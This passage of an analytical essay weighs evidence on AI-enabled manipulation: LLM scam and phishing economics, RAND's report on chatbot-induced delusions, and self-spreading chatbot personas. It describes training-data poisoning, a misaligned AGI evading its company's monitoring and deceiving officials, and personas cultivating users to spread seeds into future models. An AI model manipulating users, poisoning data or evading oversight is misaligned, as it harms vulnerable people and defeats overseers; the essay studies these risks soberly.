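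This would change which people are worth pursuing. A scammer who can profitably talk to 200 doubters for every victim no longer needs a story that drives the doubters away, and can tell a plausible one. Manish Goregaokar similarly warns in Complex Systems' *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc.* that people who feel safe because they would never fall for a Nigerian prince scam should expect more sophisticated cons.

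The $1 in the example is plausible. Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents to run a political conversation in 2025, so a dollar would have bought about 20. But a complete scam takes more than conversation, and the people running the scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied still found trafficked workers cheaper than the models.

Experiments on phishing, which uses deceptive emails to get people to click on a link, give only partial support. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024) reports a test on 112 people. GPT-4's emails got 37% of recipients to click, compared with 74% for emails that people wrote using a set of expert rules and 62% for GPT-4's emails that followed the same rules. The article concludes that AI drastically lowers the cost of targeted phishing while maintaining or even raising its success rate. Even "maintaining"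 overstates these results, though GPT-4 is now an old model. The groups were also small, and the test measured clicks, the part of a scam that Schneier and Raghavan thought mattered least, rather than whether people sent money.

AI may reduce false alarms as well as costs. Schneier and Raghavan expected scammers to combine language models with the files that data brokers keep on almost everyone, according to *LLMs and Phishing* (2023), Vumetric's summary of their essay. A chatbot that someone had confided in for months would have even better information for screening them. Williams and colleagues trained small models that learned to single out susceptible users without being told to. *Playing with the dials of belief* (2026) describes a hypothetical worst case in which AI agents adjust their own settings to each person's psychological and clinical profile, with the explicit aim of bringing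 on or worsening mental illness.

Even when conversation is cheap, a manipulator faces other difficulties, including the cost of finding victims. In the example, the scammer has to screen 20,000 people to find each victim, so even at a cent per person, screening adds $200 per victim.

Detection is a more serious problem. If one in 100 of the people pursued reports the attempt, there are two reports for every success. A scammer who has already moved the money may not care, but a secret political operation could fail if a single report reaches a journalist. Attackers who use a commercial chatbot also leave records with the company that runs it. They can avoid this by running a model on their own computers, but then they have to find their own audience, and Chen and colleagues found that recruiting people cost far more than talking to them. In *LLMs and Phishing*, the version of their essay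 on Schneier's blog, Schneier and Raghavan expect defences to catch up eventually, after a bad period.

Cheap conversation helps a manipulator least when the target is a particular person. A scammer can use any susceptible person with savings, but a spy may be after a secret that only 500 people have access to. If one person in 10,000 is susceptible, there is a 95% chance that none of the 500 is, and more conversation won't change that. An army of two million would contain about 200 susceptible people, but most of them would have jobs of no interest to the spy. To manipulate a chosen official reliably, the spy would need a method that works on most people. The persuasion experiments, unlike the spirals, are some evidence that such methods exist, at least for moderate changes of opinion.

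### RAND on national security

*Manipulating Minds*, the RAND report that counted 49 documented cases, takes the perspective of a government that fears its rivals. It finds that estimates of scale depend largely on how one defines the symptoms. For example, OpenAI's weekly figure for possible psychosis or mania is 70 times Alexander's strict estimate of new cases a year.

The leading hypothesis in *Manipulating Minds* is that the delusions develop through a feedback loop between chatbot and user. Treyger and colleagues consider three scenarios for who might start this loop.

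In the accidental drift scenario, ordinary chatbots reinforce delusions without anyone intending it, as they do now. Treyger and colleagues expect the most plausible versions of this to be limited in scale and not concentrated among people who could affect national security. According to Matthew Turner, an emergency physician who summarized their report for Homeland Security Today, they also consider mass delusion on the model of the Rwandan genocide, in which one group comes to believe it must destroy another, but judge it unlikely. A slight rise in murders, suicides and other violence is more likely, and over several years that would still do great harm in a country as large as the United States.

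In weaponization, an adversary induces delusions on purpose. Kiplinger lists several possible methods from the report, such as creating hundreds of fake websites for AI developers to collect as training data, or hacking a target's devices and installing a tampered model. Turner adds that an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training data might be able to corrupt a model's answers. He gives the example of "bixonimania", a disease that Swedish researchers invented and that several models later described as real. It also appeared in peer-reviewed papers. But a false claim about a disease is not a delusion, and a poisoned model gives its false answer to everyone who asks, which makes the attack easier to discover.

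An attack aimed at one person is more worrying. In Turner's account, an adversary picks an intelligence officer, tries to separate the officer from friends, fills the officer's social media feed with conspiracy theories, and encourages ever heavier use of a chatbot. Kiplinger describes an official who comes to believe that a chatbot is sentient and deserves obedience. Nobody has documented such an attack. The attacker would need detailed knowledge of the target and control over several channels at once, so the low price of text would save them very little.

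Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A severely misaligned AGI might induce delusions to further its own aims. It would already have access to officials if they consulted it every day. It would also have subtler options than inducing psychosis. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* describes one, in which a trusted adviser lies about a colleague.

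Treyger and colleagues find similar constraints in all the scenarios and group them as technological and practical, biopsychological, market-based, and strategic. One practical constraint is that leading AI companies would probably detect a foreign campaign quickly. Two of the biopsychological constraints are that many people are unlikely to be susceptible at all and that beliefs seldom lead to the action an attacker wants. According to Kiplinger, users with delusions more often stop taking their medicine or withdraw from other people than commit violence.

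Companies have added safeguards because these cases are bad for business, but they have also often built chatbots to hold people's attention, which the report says "unintentionally rewards" conspiratorial exchanges. The constraints also look weaker for an AGI than for a foreign government, because a company can more easily spot an intruder misusing its model than a misaligned model that knows how the company monitors it.

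The report concludes that the most concerning of the plausible harms would come from deliberate attacks or a misaligned AGI, directed at individuals or defined groups whose impaired judgment could affect national security. This seems right, but the conclusion rests on how much damage one compromised official could do, because there are no cases from which to estimate how likely an attack is to work. Kiplinger goes further than the evidence when it states that China or Russia "will weaponize" AI in this way. In the line Kiplinger quotes, the report says only that adversaries are interested in psychological effects and will use the tools they have.

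Even if cases of drift are not concentrated among people in important positions, some may still occur there. The Pentagon gave its staff chatbots in 2026, and some government workers also use unapproved ones. If drift affected one person in 10,000 each year, an organization with two million members would have 200 cases a year, even if no enemy tried to cause them.

RAND recommends that doctors ask patients about heavy chatbot use, that armed forces train people to resist false beliefs, including people with no known history of psychosis, and that government agencies rehearse their response to an attack. Training everyone is sensible, because any attempt to identify vulnerable officials in advance would face the same problem of false positives that Herley describes for scammers. A test that caught half of the vulnerable officials and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would put about 200 sound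 officials under suspicion for each vulnerable one it caught. A scammer can absorb 200 mistakes at a dollar each, but an army could not accept wrongly suspecting that many of its own officers.

### Whether deluded people make useful allies

Some manipulators want helpers more than victims. A misaligned AI, for instance, might need people to move money, run computers or argue on its behalf.

A manipulator can gain a lot by deceiving one person whom others trust. Dark Reading's *Will Generative AI Kill Nigerian Prince Scam* describes Xu, a Harvard professor to whom email scammers had promised $50 million. Xu collected a six-figure sum from 35 friends, students and associates by telling them it was for research on SARS, and sent all of it to the scammers. One contributor had remortgaged a house. The scammers could not have raised that money from Xu's friends themselves. But Xu ended up in court,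 facing bail of $600,000.

Xu was useful because his friends trusted him and he could still tell a convincing lie. Delusions tend to destroy both advantages. On Christmas Day 2021, a 19-year-old man climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot he called Sarai, which said it was impressed when he told it he was an assassin. According to Turner, he wandered about for two hours, and when police stopped him near the Queen's private residence, he told them he was there to kill her. Turner regards the case as AI-induced psychosis, though the messages do not show that the plan came from the chatbot. Whether or not it did, his readiness to tell police the plan would have made him a poor accomplice.

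Other severely affected users end up in hospital, and *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) notes that reports have linked long chatbot use to several deaths. A manipulator would do better with people who believe something false, stay well enough to function and want to help. Adele Lopez thinks chatbots have already produced such people by accident.

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Lopez looked through hundreds and possibly thousands of Reddit accounts. Many belonged to people who said they had "awakened" a persona, a lasting character with a name and a personality, in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. In a typical case, the user introduced the persona to Reddit in May 2025 and was soon posting little except what it wrote. By June the user was working on a project with it. Some users published "seeds", short prompts meant to awaken similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others saved "spores",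 files for restoring a particular persona later, or campaigned for AI rights. Many wrote manifestos about spirals and consciousness, often with the stated aim of getting them into future models' training data.

Lopez tried a few of the seeds on a later version of ChatGPT, and about half produced a persona of the right kind, so what the users were doing worked, at least on a small scale. Psychosis was "the exception, not the rule" among these users. Lopez considers many cases fairly benign but thinks most did the user some harm, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. The strongest predictors were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. Most of the users did not seem like people who would have started such a project on their own.

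The numbers are uncertain. Lopez went looking for accounts that fitted the pattern, and does not know how many people talked to GPT-4o without any of this happening. Lopez found only a few transcripts, so the essay infers most of the conversations from public posts. Some of the posters may have been writing fiction or playing along. Lopez dates the surge to the start of April 2025, before ChatGPT's new memory feature and the sycophantic update, and suspects that an update on 27 March caused it. But one commenter on the essay thought the pattern had existed before 2025.

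It is also unclear whether the personas or the users were behind the projects. Lopez believes that the personas drive the behaviour, but stresses that a parasite need not intend anything. Another commenter thought that users acted partly out of a sense of self-importance that the chatbot had inflated. If so, the feedback loop behind the spirals also explains the projects, and no persona needs aims of its own. The projects achieved little in any case. Moderators of ordinary forums quickly removed the posts, and Lopez describes the plans for replacing human civilization as "very silly".

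Raymond Douglas, in *Persona Parasitology*, takes the comparison with parasites further and asks how much harm a spreading persona can afford to do to its user. The thing that spreads, in Douglas's view, is a pattern of text and ideas rather than the persona itself, so a persona can be sincerely kind while the pattern behind it does damage. How much damage depends on how the pattern travels:

- **Through a long relationship with one user.** The user has to keep coming back, so a psychotic break is usually a loss. Douglas points out that a user in an institution is not much help.
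- **Through posts to other people.** The user has to stay well only long enough to post. Visible illness makes a bad advertisement, although a dramatic breakdown can also attract attention.
- **Through the training data of later models.** The user has to upload the text once, and what happens to them afterwards makes no difference.

Douglas therefore worries about personas that win as much devotion as possible while leaving the user just able to cope, though this is a prediction from biology rather than a finding. Douglas said that if the personas still all looked alike in late 2026, it would count against the idea that selection is shaping them. A purposeful manipulator who wants a helper for more than a day also has a motive to keep that helper sane.

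The campaign to keep GPT-4o shows how attached people can become to a chatbot without being deluded. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, many saying they had lost a companion or collaborator, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI finally retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the last count before then, so 0.1% would be at most 800,000 people.

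That figure measures use of the model, not support for the campaign, and it is low partly because free users could no longer select GPT-4o. Many of those who wanted it back had ordinary reasons, such as preferring the way it wrote, and customers complain when a company withdraws a product they like. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay written with AI assistance, says that some users sent OpenAI employees death threats in the model's own words. If that happened, those users went further than complaining, but threats made on a model's behalf also give a company another reason to get rid of it.

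GPT-4o's users got a company to reverse a decision within days, and the model stayed available for another six months, though nobody has shown that GPT-4o organized the protest or tried to survive. The users did this by cancelling subscriptions, writing posts and explaining what they wanted, all of which would have been harder for people who had lost touch with reality.
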